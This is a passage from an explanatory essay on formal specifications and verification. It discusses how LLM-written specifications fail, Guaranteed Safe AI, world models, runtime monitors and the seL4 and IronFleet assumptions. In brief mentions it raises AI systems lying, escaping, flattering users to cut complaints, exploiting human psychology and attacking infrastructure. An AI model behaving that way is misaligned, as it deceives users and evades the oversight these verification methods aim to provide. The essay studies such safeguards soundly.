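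The third draft adds that every number must occur as often in the output as in the input. Now the output has to contain 1, 2 and 3 once each, in ascending order, so [1, 2, 3] is the only answer left. If the specification required only that the same numbers appear in both lists, a program could turn [3, 1, 1] into [1, 3, 3]. And if each number had to be larger than the one before, instead of "at least as large", no output would be acceptable for [1, 1].

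This settles the matter for plain numbers, but not for records. Suppose a clinic sorts its patients by age, and the list contains Ana (30), Ben (25) and Cem (30). Ben comes first, and the specification accepts Ana and Cem in either order. But if the original list was in order of arrival, the staff may expect patients of the same age to stay in that order. The specification is then unsound, and needs another clause requiring this. If nobody cares about the order, adding the clause would make the specification incomplete, because it would rule out some good sorting programs. The word "sort" doesn't specify which is meant, and the clinic may never have thought about it.

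### Specifications that every program meets

Suppose the precondition for sorting requires a list to have at least one item, but a clause left over from an earlier version requires its length to be 0. No list satisfies both, so the proof covers no inputs and even a program that returns random numbers would pass. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls a result vacuous in this case, and also when the postcondition is simply "true".

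A rule can hold for the wrong reason, as when "every request gets a reply" is true of a system because nobody ever makes a request. Researchers in model checking call this vacuity and have dealt with it for decades. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces a method for detecting it to Beer and colleagues in 2001, and commercial model checkers now test for it routinely.

A specification can also be vacuous for nearly all inputs. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example from the CLEVER benchmark, a task to compute the area of a triangle from its base and height. The reference specification has one requirement for a base of zero and another for every other base, but the clauses are grouped so that both requirements apply only when the base is zero. The specification therefore accepts an area of 999 for a triangle with base 2 and height 3. A search for a contradictory precondition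 would not find this error.

### Five ways to check a specification

*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that verification tools offer little help in judging the specification itself. Someone who has to judge one can do the following:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Try known good and bad input-output pairs, such as [3, 1, 2] with [1, 2, 3] and with [0, 0, 0] | A wrong verdict on any pair tried | A wrong verdict on any other pair |
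| Write wrong programs, such as one that always returns an empty list, and see whether they verify | A postcondition that is too loose, or a contradictory precondition | Errors that nobody thought to write, and requirements that are too strict |
| Find an input that satisfies the precondition | A contradictory precondition | A precondition that excludes some of the inputs people need |
| Compare versions that different people or models wrote independently | Mistakes in one version, and different readings of the task | Mistakes that all the versions share |
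| Ask the user about the differences | Which reading the user meant | Questions that nobody raised, and the user's own mistakes |

**Input-output pairs.** Wang and colleagues measured how many mistakes such pairs catch. They started with 395 AI-written specifications that were provably equivalent to a reference, and changed one clause at a time to make the specification too strict or too loose. This gave 943 faulty specifications. Their tests caught 771 of them, or 82%, but did much better on some kinds of fault than on others:

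| Fault | Caught |
|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | 391 of 394 |
| Precondition too loose | 46 of 62 |
| Postcondition too loose | 334 of 415 |
| Postcondition too strict | 0 of 72 |

The result was zero because the good outputs in the tests came from running a reference program, and Wang and colleagues kept an altered specification only if that program still met it. A stricter postcondition therefore still accepted everything the program produced. The clinic could have the same problem. If all its examples of good output come from a program that keeps patients of the same age in order of arrival, none of them can show that the specification wrongly requires this order. The clinic would have to include some good outputs that its program wouldn't produce.

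Other faults went undetected because the tests lacked a case that would expose them. One altered specification no longer required a list's stated length, N, to be above 0. Each invalid test input broke another rule, that the list must actually have N items, so the altered specification still rejected them all.

Bad outputs can also be generated automatically. Lahiri describes a method that alters correct outputs and counts how many of the altered ones the specification rejects. The method exposed a weak Dafny specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". The specification was for finding the elements that two lists share. It required everything in the output to be in both lists, but it didn't require everything in both lists to be in the output, so an empty list met it.

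**Wrong programs.** A wrong program tests the specification on every input, whereas a pair tests it on only one. *MutDafny* (2025) automatically makes small changes to verified Dafny programs and checks whether they still verify. In one case, removing an "if" block made a program return an empty list every time, and the program still met its specification. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) uses 32 handwritten faulty versions of a program called SimpleMultiSig and runs the prover on each to make sure that the proof fails. This tests the prover as well as the specification.

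A changed program that still verifies may behave exactly like the original, in which case the specification isn't at fault. If verification fails, the old loop invariants may no longer fit the changed code, so the failure doesn't prove that the specification excludes the bug.

**Looking for an input that satisfies the precondition** takes almost no effort and can reveal errors that tests of outputs can miss. Nair and colleagues wrote specifications for the simple task of returning any integer larger than the input x. The postcondition y > x correctly classified all six good pairs and all six bad ones. When they added a precondition that is always false, the postcondition still got a perfect score, but the specification accepted none of the three inputs it was supposed to cover. With the precondition x > 0, it accepted one of the three. Looking for a single acceptable input would have exposed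 the always-false precondition but not x > 0, which is too narrow, so it's better to try every kind of input that the program will have to handle.

**Independent versions.** If two people write specifications separately and a solver proves them equivalent, a mistake by one of them is unlikely to remain. The proof is less reassuring when the same language model writes both specifications. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.6-Flash for 30 specifications of a program that returns the last position at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. The most common version, with eight of the 30, wrongly accepted −1 for every list. Only five were correct, so a vote would have picked a wrong version.

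Dai and colleagues reduce these shared mistakes by making the model write the specification in two languages, which they create for each task. They build both languages from fragments of the model's earlier attempts, but cut the fragments differently for each, so the model can't write the same formula in both with only the names changed. They accept a specification only if a solver proves the two versions are equivalent. Compared with the best alternative they tried, this raised the proportion of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on one set of problems and 42.9% on another. They judged correctness by tests, so some specifications counted as correct may still have faults.

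Disagreement is harder to interpret than agreement, since a solver may fail to prove that two versions of a specification are equivalent even when they are. In an example from Nair and colleagues, one specification requires the output to equal x + y, and the other requires the output minus x minus y to equal 0. An automatic search found no proof that the two are equivalent.

**Asking the user.** When two versions of a specification really differ, they give different verdicts on at least one input, and a person can look at that input. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. Someone who can't read a formal specification can easily say which result they want.

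A system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which outputs are right. Lahiri reports that in a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems.

Comparing candidate programs reveals an ambiguity only if the programs differ, and sometimes they don't. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in Ansible, a language for managing remote computers from a central one. The researchers asked six language models for code to copy a file from one path to another, and meant both paths to be on the remote machine. All six wrote code that copied the file from the central machine to the remote one, so comparing their programs would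 not have shown that the location of the first path was ambiguous.

Councilman and colleagues therefore have the user read the specification itself. They designed a formal language that looks like English, with sentences such as "create user with name=ansible". The user confirms that the sentence is right, and a verifier checks the code against it. On 21 tasks, the verifier verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. These figures measure the verifier, not how often users would approve a sentence that doesn't match what they meant.

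Readable names can make that mistake more likely. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a specification called MaxCorrect, which is meant to require that the output be the largest number in a list. Its definition requires only that the output not be negative, so for [5, 3, 7] it accepts 0. A user who saw only the name would probably approve it.

### How well language models write specifications

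Lahiri calls translating informal intent into checkable specifications "intent formalization", and argues that it matters more for reliable software than getting AI to write better code. The specification can range from a few tests, or some conditions that the program checks as it runs, to a complete contract in a language like Dafny, or a description so detailed that a tool can generate the code from it. This approach has had some early successes. Postconditions that language models wrote for large Java projects caught about one in eight of the real bugs in one collection. Another system turned the written standards for 20 network formats into formal descriptions, from which a compiler produced verified code for reading those formats.

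*Verus-SpecGym* tests the full-contract version of the task. Agarwal and colleagues took 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest website, and had AI agents write a precondition and a postcondition for each. The agents could run the Verus verifier and saw three sample tests. Agarwal and colleagues then compiled each specification into a program that accepts or rejects inputs and outputs, and ran it on hidden tests. A typical problem had over 200 hidden tests, covering all four kinds of mistake in the search example.

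Many of the tests came from "hacks", which are inputs that contestants write to break each other's solutions. If Codeforces rejects a hack as invalid, the precondition should reject it too. If the hack is valid, the attacked program's output becomes a good or bad example, depending on whether Codeforces accepts that output.

Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% of the specifications right, GPT-5.3-Codex 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%. Three open-weight models got between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications didn't compile. These models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better. Without the tests for unsound specifications, GPT-5.3-Codex would have appeared to get 77% right, because many of its specifications accepted everything they should but also some things they shouldn't.

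Most of these errors don't come from misunderstanding the problem. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a correct Python program for 153 of the 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification. This weakens the hope that specifications will catch mistakes in AI-written code, since the code was more reliable than the specification on these problems. The model also missed many of its own errors, judging 49 of 191 faulty specifications to be correct.

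Wang and colleagues studied programs that Verus had accepted against specifications written by AI. They ran four existing systems with five somewhat older models, including GPT-4o, on 762 tasks. Of the 7,081 accepted programs they analysed, 42.3% had a specification that wasn't vacuous, passed every test and was proved equivalent to the reference. Many of the remaining specifications may still be right, because the only evidence against them was a failed attempt to prove equivalence. About 24% of the accepted programs had a specification with stronger evidence against it, usually a failed test.

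Total vacuity was rare. Wang and colleagues found it in 104 of the 7,081 specifications. *Re:Form* (2025) found that among 115 failures by a small model that wrote Dafny, four specifications were trivial and 60 were too weak. Screening for vacuity is therefore worthwhile, but it misses most inadequate specifications. Wang and colleagues' study includes a more typical weak specification, for a program that returns the shortest list in a collection. It required the output to be as short as the shortest list but didn't require it to be in the collection, so given [1, 2] and [3], it accepted [9].

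A system that gets more programs verified may also write worse specifications. Using GPT-4o, AutoVerus produced programs that Verus accepted for 77.0% of tasks, and StarVerus did so for 73.4%. But about 13% of the AutoVerus specifications had a postcondition that is always true, compared with 0.4% for StarVerus.

The reference specifications also have faults. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 of the 762 because they looked suspicious, and concluded that 36 were probably defective. When they repaired one, ten of the eleven AI-written specifications that had appeared wrong turned out to be equivalent to the repaired version.

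Errors in the testing software can also distort the results. Nair and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, write Lean specifications for 350 tasks in four ways. On the 189 tasks from the VERINA benchmark, Lean accepted between 85% and 96% of the attempts as well-formed, but a well-formed specification can still be wrong. Behavioural tests were supposed to check whether the specifications were right, but 357 of the 469 failures involved errors in the test software. One apparently correct specification, for sorting a list and removing duplicates, scored zero because Lean couldn't evaluate it on the examples. We therefore can't tell from this study how often the model's specifications were wrong.

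None of these studies started from a program extracted from a network. For such a program, it's safer to write the specification from a description of the task, before anyone looks at the code. If a language model is shown the code and asked what it is supposed to do, the model may describe a bug as a requirement, and the proof will then succeed for the same reason as with the adder's circular carry rule. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) classifies such specifications as "misled" by the code.

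### Why no proof can close the gap

All these checks compare the specification S with something else, such as a set of examples or a person's answers. Neither they nor any better tool could prove that S matches the intent I, because a proof connects one formal statement to another and the intent isn't a formal statement. Someone could write the intent as a formal statement I′ and prove that S is equivalent to it. But then we would need to know whether I′ matches what the person meant, which is the same question we had about S.

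Councilman and colleagues describe intent as picking out the set of programs the user would be happy with. Only the user knows what is in that set, so no computation can test whether a given program belongs to it, and a user who can't program can't check either. They therefore say that the problem itself, not their system's design, requires the user to check the specification. Sometimes even the user doesn't know yet. If the clinic has never thought about patients of the same age, its intent doesn't settle how to order them until someone asks.

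Lahiri agrees that only the user can say whether a specification is right, but thinks we can still measure and improve specifications. This seems correct. We have no proof that the three-part definition of sorting matches what people mean by the word, but hardly anyone doubts it, because it is short and has held for every example people have tried. It's also much easier to read than most sorting programs, and the same specification works for all of them, so a person who checks its three parts carefully can leave any number of programs to the verifier.

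The benefit is smaller when the specification is as long and complicated as the code. A proof that P meets S covers every input, but our confidence that S is right still comes from examples, comparisons and careful reading, any of which can miss a rare case just as ordinary testing can. *MutDafny* cites a study that found 16 faults in three formally verified distributed systems, some of which came from wrong or incomplete specifications.

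Narrowing the gap also requires someone who can recognize a wrong answer. Almost anyone can see that [0, 0, 0] isn't the sorted version of [3, 1, 2], but many of the harms people want AI systems to avoid are much harder to define.

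## Specifying safety for systems that act in the world

We can tell whether a list is sorted by looking at it, but whether a dose of a drug is safe depends on what the patient has already had, what comes next and how the patient's body handles it. A safety specification for a system that acts in the world therefore has to cover sequences of actions and their consequences, as well as single outputs.

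### A drug pump that obeys its specification

In an invented example, a hospital pump runs a program that decides how much painkiller to give each time the patient presses a button. The postcondition is that the output never exceeds 5 mg, and a verifier has accepted the proof. One patient presses the button every five minutes and receives twelve 5 mg doses in an hour. The total of 60 mg is a dangerous overdose, even though every output met the specification.

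The proof is valid, but it covers each call separately, and the danger comes from many calls together. To repair the specification, the hospital adds a limit of 10 mg in any 60-minute period. The program must now keep a log of doses and times. At each request, it subtracts the doses given in the last hour from 10 mg to find the remaining allowance. It then gives the smallest of three amounts: the requested dose, 5 mg, or the remaining allowance.

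The invariant is that the last hour's total is at most 10 mg. This is true at the start, when the log is empty. A new dose can't break it, because the program never gives more than the remaining allowance. Between doses, the total can only fall as old doses drop out. The patient who presses every five minutes now gets 5 mg twice, then nothing until the first dose is an hour old.

But the hospital doesn't care about milligrams per hour for their own sake. It wants the amount of drug in the patient's body to stay at or below a safe level, say 30 mg, and whether the hourly limit achieves this depends on how fast the body removes the drug. Let r be the fraction that remains after an hour. The pump gave at most 10 mg in the last hour, and all of it may still be there. It gave at most 10 mg in the hour before that, of which at most 10r remains, and so on. So the amount in the body never exceeds

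10 + 10r + 10r² + … = 10/(1 − r) mg.

If the body removes half the drug every hour, the amount in the body never exceeds 20 mg, and the patient is safe however long the treatment lasts. A patient with failing kidneys might remove only a tenth every hour. If that patient gets 10 mg at the start of each hour, in two quick presses, the amount in the body rises to 10, 19, 27.1 and then 34.4 mg, passing the safe level at the fourth hour's dose. The proof of the hourly limit is equally valid for both patients.

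The repaired specification protects the patient only if r is at most two-thirds, the patient had none of the drug beforehand, no nurse gives more by hand, and 30 mg is safe for someone of this weight who takes these other medicines. The hospital could write all of this into the precondition, but the program can't check most of it from its inputs. A pump that never gives any of the drug meets every version of the specification but leaves the patient in pain.

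### When nobody can write down the right answer

The pump at least has a numerical upper limit. But people often use networks because they can't state the right answer as a rule, such as when recognizing a pedestrian or diagnosing a patient.

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch specifications for several applications, some of which they describe as ambitious. For translating a program from C to Rust, the new program has to do the same as the old one, without certain kinds of security flaw, so the correct output is whatever the old program produces. For an AI system that diagnoses patients, the specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment. This restates the task, and a verifier would have nothing to check until someone had defined a correct diagnosis.

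People can usually write down only some of the properties a safe system needs. For example, a diagnosis program could be proved never to recommend a drug on the patient's allergy list and still misdiagnose every disease. The proof would be useful, but only testing could show whether the diagnoses are accurate.

Specifying the whole system instead of the network inside it can help, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach. Engineers can require a car to keep a minimum distance from anything in the road, even though nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The car can then obey the rule even if the network mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist. If the network misses the pedestrian completely, the car may well break the rule, so a proof would still need an assumption about what the network can fail to detect.

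### Narrow and broad properties

Tegmark and Omohundro want to prove very different kinds of properties. They say it's quite easy to specify formally that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. They also want people to be able to require that an artificial general intelligence "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons".

The credentials property is narrow because it concerns events inside a machine that people built, where "access" and "valid" can be defined exactly. The properties in the quotation are broad, since they depend on what is true, what people do with the system's output, and how biology works. A narrow property is easier to prove partly because it leaves so much out. For example, if an attacker tricks an employee into revealing a password and uses it to break in, the break-in doesn't violate the specification because the attacker has valid credentials.

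A broad property can sound just as simple. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, so a proof would need a very detailed world model. We could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but then we would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. Either way, people disagree about borderline cases of harm.

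Replacing harm with something measurable causes other problems. The number of user complaints, for example, might track harmful advice fairly well in ordinary use. But a system that searches hard for ways to reduce complaints may settle on flattery because it works better than good advice. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate, especially when the system is good at planning.

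Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, goes further and argues that no specification of harm can be complete. Young treats the truth about what is harmful as a random quantity and measures our uncertainty about it by its entropy. Young claims to prove that a specification always carries less information about harm than that entropy, unless the entropy is zero. But the standard inequality Young cites shows only that the specification can't carry more. To show that it must carry less, Young also assumes that harm is external to the specification, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

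A safety specification can forbid many harmless things as long as it also forbids everything harmful. A hospital, for example, may set a limit far below any dangerous dose. The difficulty is doing this while keeping the system useful.

Young proposes limiting what a machine can physically do, such as its speed, force and reach, just as a circuit breaker cuts the current whatever the software is doing. For the pump, this might mean a cartridge that holds only 10 mg. The cartridge limits the dose without any definition of harm, though someone still has to know that 10 mg is safe for this patient.

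### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a general answer called Guaranteed Safe AI. It combines a world model, a safety specification that says which states of that model are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system stays within those states. For the pump, the world model describes how the drug builds up and leaves the body, with r at most two-thirds. The specification is that the amount never exceeds 30 mg, and the sum above is the proof.

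"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. At the bottom there is no explicit model, only assumptions hidden in the training data. Higher up are models that experts have audited, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. The top level needs no model because the property holds in every possible world. The pump's limit of 5 mg per call is close to the top because it holds for any patient, but for the same reason it gives no information about what the drug does to the patient.

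To see what the proof leaves open, let W be the set of all sequences of events that the world model allows while the system is running, and let G be the set that the safety specification accepts. The verifier proves that every sequence in W is also in G. To conclude that the system is safe, we also need to know that

- everything that really happens is in W, and
- everything in G is acceptable to the people concerned.

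The specification gap appears when G contains something unacceptable, but it can now also appear when W leaves out something that really happens. Even if the hospital is right that 30 mg is safe, the pump may still poison someone because the model has the wrong value of r. The model and the safety limit together determine which doses the proof allows, so an error in either can permit a harmful dose. Nobody can prove that W contains everything that really happens, because a patient, like an intention, isn't a formal object.

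We can make this more plausible by putting more into W. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an early 2025 defence of the approach, calls this a sound overapproximation. The model gives a range that contains the true value instead of predicting it exactly. The pump's model does this by allowing any r up to two-thirds, even one that changes from hour to hour, and the proof still works.

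A wider model makes it harder to prove a useful system safe. If W also includes patients who remove none of the drug, a pump is provably safe only if it gives at most 30 mg over the patient's whole stay, which would leave most patients without pain relief. For some tasks, it may be impossible to prove a useful system safe under any model wide enough to trust.

Model error can also enter the guarantee as a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is an hour and ε is 0.001, this lower bound is 97.6% for a day but about 49% for 30 days. The true risk may be much lower than the bound implies, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. But ε is an estimate, and the proof doesn't confirm it.

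Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that any AI system that could carry out complicated plans against us would itself need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it seems, because an attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan in circumstances it has chosen, while a proof has to cover every plan. Their stronger answer is that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets people examine them.

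### How much of the world can anyone model?

Andrew Dickson published a long critique of this work in 2024, covering both Guaranteed Safe AI and the earlier paper by Tegmark and Omohundro. Omohundro, who co-authored both, replied at length, and others joined the discussion.

Dickson argues that proofs work on symbols, not on the world, so at best they can guarantee something about a rough approximation over a short time. A proof that a drone will never crash would be worth a lot of money, so if anyone could produce one, we would expect to see it already. Companies have spent heavily on self-driving cars and use formal methods on parts of the software, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

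Omohundro replied that very few of the world's five million bridges fall down, because engineers have design rules that work. An AI system could supply each new design with a machine-checkable proof that it follows those rules. Another participant objected that the rules work for engineers who want the bridge to stand, but someone who wanted it to collapse could obey every rule and exploit whatever they omit. Omohundro agreed that current practice wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries, and said that proofs should cover every action available to a specified class of adversaries.

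Dickson is right that this doesn't guarantee anything about the world, because the class of adversaries is part of the world model and a real attacker may fall outside that class. But Dickson may undervalue approximations. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade without anyone having to prove that a bridge could never fall.

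In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a formal verification of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision. One commenter in the debate cited it as evidence that the technology is mature. Another, who had read the paper, pointed out that the proof covers part of the problem and assumes that aircraft respond correctly and have no mechanical faults. A partial proof that depends on such assumptions seems to be roughly what is possible for a physical system with well-understood motion and a small set of actions.

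Omohundro answered the claim about short periods well, pointing out that a proof doesn't have to simulate events one after another. For an ideal weight on a spring, conservation of energy limits the motion for all time, and the pump's bound of 10/(1 − r) similarly holds for a treatment of any length. A sceptic replied that nobody should expect such neat laws for complex cognitive systems built from neural networks. Omohundro agreed that their behaviour would be hard to predict in detail, but thought we could still put limits around it.

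A more ambitious claim was that if a system is safe, a proof of its safety must exist. Omohundro cited Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that anything true in every situation the axioms allow can be proved from those axioms. A patient whose body clears half the drug each hour is safe with the pump, but if the axioms also allow for patients with failing kidneys, that safety can't be proved from them. The theorem helps only if the world model contains the facts that make the system safe.

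### Simulating a body or checking a signature

Dickson's main example of complexity is a DNA synthesizer that provably makes nothing harmful. Dickson argues that to predict what a new virus would do to someone, we would have to simulate the virus and the whole human body over years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single minimal cell, much simpler than a human one, for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation may be even harder to model, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context, and the modeller can't know whose mind to model.

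Omohundro said the proposal was instead for the synthesizer to make only sequences that a regulator or safety committee had signed with a cryptographic key. The proof would show that the machine refuses all others. People would decide which sequences are safe, as they do now in high-security laboratories, so nobody would need to simulate a body.

Another participant complained that Dickson had attacked a broader claim than anyone had made, since Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of synthesizers that provably can't make "certain pathogens". The complaint is fair about that example, but Tegmark and Omohundro also describe a world in which AI systems for biochemical design would produce only designs that are provably safe for humans. Dickson's objection applies fully to that proposal.

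The narrower proposal still works, but it provides a different kind of safety. A proof about signatures shows that the machine makes only sequences the committee has signed. If the committee signs a sequence that turns out to be dangerous, the machine will make it. Such a machine would still be a great improvement on synthesizers that make whatever anyone asks for.

A model also needs a starting point, and Dickson doubts that anyone could measure a person in enough detail. Scientists at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. They propose to infer those facts from data and allow for the uncertainty.

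How serious this is depends on what the proof has to show. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains that an exact prediction needs exact initial data, but proving that a quantity stays within a limit may need very little. If a patient's body removes at least half the drug every hour, a blood test showing no more than 20 mg at the start is enough to prove that the pump keeps the amount at or below 30 mg, and nobody has to map the patient's cells. For a new virus, however, we don't know which few measurements would be enough.

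The participants also disagreed about how strong a guarantee has to be. Dickson took the aim to be a failure rate of 0%, and Martinez Suñe objected that Guaranteed Safe AI aims at a bound on the probability of harm. Dickson replied that a synthesizer with a 1% chance of producing a pathogen would be of little interest. This is right when there is an attacker, because someone who can try 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A useful bound would have to cover the whole series of attempts, whatever the attacker does. For accidents, a small risk can be acceptable, as it is with bridges.

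### Requests that are harmless one at a time

One commenter raised a problem that arises even without biology or physics. We can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, or that nobody can break into it. But suppose an old database server somewhere on the internet has an unknown bug that a particular sequence of ordinary requests triggers. How could we prove that our program will never send that sequence?

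The proof would need a model of every server the program might contact, including undiscovered bugs. Forbidding all contact would prevent the program from doing its job. As with the pump, each action is acceptable and the harm comes from the sequence, but the hospital knew which total to limit, while here nobody knows which sequences are dangerous. The commenter thought proving a DNA sequence harmless would be the same kind of problem, only much harder.

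Omohundro's general answer was to make infrastructure safe against attacks by AI, which means verifying the infrastructure rather than the AI. For example, if the designers of a database prove that no sequence of requests can corrupt it or reveal its secrets, it doesn't matter who sends the requests or why.

Designers can also make such proofs easier. Omohundro pointed out that we can choose to build systems we know how to verify, which answers the objection that no method can verify every possible program. For example, it may be impossible to predict how long a program will take to search for a solution, but the designer can add a time limit and a safe fallback, and then prove that the program always stops in time.

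This is a good answer for databases and locks once someone has replaced the old ones, though Omohundro expects the transition to be very dangerous. The same answer doesn't work for everything we want to protect, because we can't redesign the human body to resist every virus or people so that nobody can manipulate them.

Even for machines, someone has to choose how much detail to model. When Omohundro cited the container ship that lost power and destroyed a bridge in Baltimore in 2024, a commenter replied that no level of detail was obviously right. A proof based on a circuit diagram is trivial and useless, because power supplies never fail in the diagram, while a proof from basic physics is out of reach. A proof between these levels could show that a modelled power supply survives a list of threats. Omohundro agreed that we can't prevent all physical failures, but said we can limit how likely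 they are and how much damage they do.

### Positions in 2025 and 2026

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that the approach deserves serious investment, but doesn't claim that it will certainly succeed. It recommends a runtime monitor that compares what happens with what the world model predicted and switches to a more cautious controller if they differ. A critic replied that it was "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible, and that monitoring would be pointless if we really had a guarantee.

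The point about monitoring seems wrong, because the guarantee depends on the world model and a monitor can detect when that model has failed. Suppose the pump's model assumes that every patient removes at least half the drug each hour, so the amount never exceeds 20 mg. In the patient with failing kidneys, the third hour's dose brings the amount to 27.1 mg. If a sensor detects this, the pump can stop before the fourth dose. A monitor is much less useful when the first sign of an error is the harm itself, as it might be with a new virus.

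A harder question, also raised in the replies to that defence, is how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI system won't exploit it. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. This could work for a car, which can allow for a pedestrian moving in any direction at up to running speed, but it's much less promising for a chatbot. If the model of people allows a reader to do anything after reading a message, then any message could be followed by a reader doing something terrible, and no message is provably safe. To rule out those behaviours, we would need to know how people respond to what they read.

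Dalrymple set up the main public programme for Guaranteed Safe AI at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA (2025) announced in November that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI and instead broaden its tools for modelling and verification, because general AI systems had improved faster than expected.

The new plan appeared in May 2026. The original aim was to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers", but in *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity. This is close to the narrow guarantees for systems people build that Omohundro defended in 2024. The programme still includes physical systems, and its list of possible uses includes balancing electricity grids and designing clinical trials.

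Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs but said there was much less evidence that it would help with modelling and specification. Ammann likewise expects trust to depend more on the specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. The programme therefore funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and research on how the people affected by a system can help decide which risks are acceptable.

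One kind of specification in the plan limits the probability of harm relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. For the pump, this would exclude harm that the illness would have caused anyway. But the model then has to predict what happens to the patient with and without the drug. A pump that never gives painkiller would also pass automatically, so the hospital would need a separate requirement that the pump relieve pain.

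## From proved code to the running system

Suppose the hospital has a specification it trusts and a proof that the pump's source code meets it. The table lists the assumptions needed for the proof to apply to the machine attached to the patient.

| Stage | Assumption | How the pump could overdose if it's false |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into another language | The new version gives the same doses | It rounds up where the original rounded down |
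| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code says | The compiler drops the check on the hourly allowance |
| Libraries | They work as documented | The log discards old doses when it fills up |
| Operating system | No other program can change the log | Another program overwrites it |
| Hardware | Memory keeps what the program stores | One flipped bit turns a recorded 5 mg (101 in binary) into 1 mg (001) |
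| Sensors | The clock is right | The clock runs twice as fast, so the hourly limit applies to half an hour |
| Code that prepares inputs | It reads the cartridge's label correctly | It halves the drug's concentration, so every dose is double |
| Code that carries out outputs | The motor delivers the dose the program chose | The motor turns too far |

All of these belong to the trusted base, as does the verifier that accepted the proof. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) also includes the specification. The verified adder depended on the item in the first row, because people had converted the adder from Python to Dafny without proving that the two versions agree.

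### What the seL4 proof assumes

Proving some of these assumptions makes the trusted base smaller. The operating-system kernel seL4 has gone unusually far in this direction, and its developers publish what is left. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs rely on the following:

- About 340 lines of assembly code, in the version for ARM processors, are correct.
- The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
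- The assembly code manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in the right starting state.
- Memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs. The developers proved conditions meant to ensure this, but no machine checked that they had thought of all the conditions.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are either absent or well behaved.
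- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the model includes every channel through which information could escape. The developers know that this one is false, because the model leaves out timing.

The compiler isn't on the list because, on some processors, an automatic tool proves that the compiled kernel matches the C code. The developers also assume that their logic is consistent and that the prover checked this proof correctly, but they advise worrying about the other assumptions first.

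An engineer can use a list like this to decide what to check. For example, a network card that can write directly to memory could overwrite the kernel, so the proof applies to the running system only if someone verifies the software that controls the card.

### Bugs found around verified code

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified research systems: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system stores copies of the same data on several servers and must keep them consistent when messages go missing or arrive twice. The team found 16 bugs, the same 16 that *MutDafny* cites.

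| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
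| Protocols that keep the copies consistent | 0 | |

IronFleet's developers didn't consider the repeated requests a bug, because their definition of correct behaviour allowed them. The bug in the build tool was more alarming. IronFleet came with a prover and libraries that were incompatible with each other, so the prover crashed on starting. The build tool failed to detect the crash message and would then accept any program.

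The zero in the last row is good evidence for verification, because these protocols are known to be hard to implement. Fonseca and colleagues found 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four unverified systems. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users.

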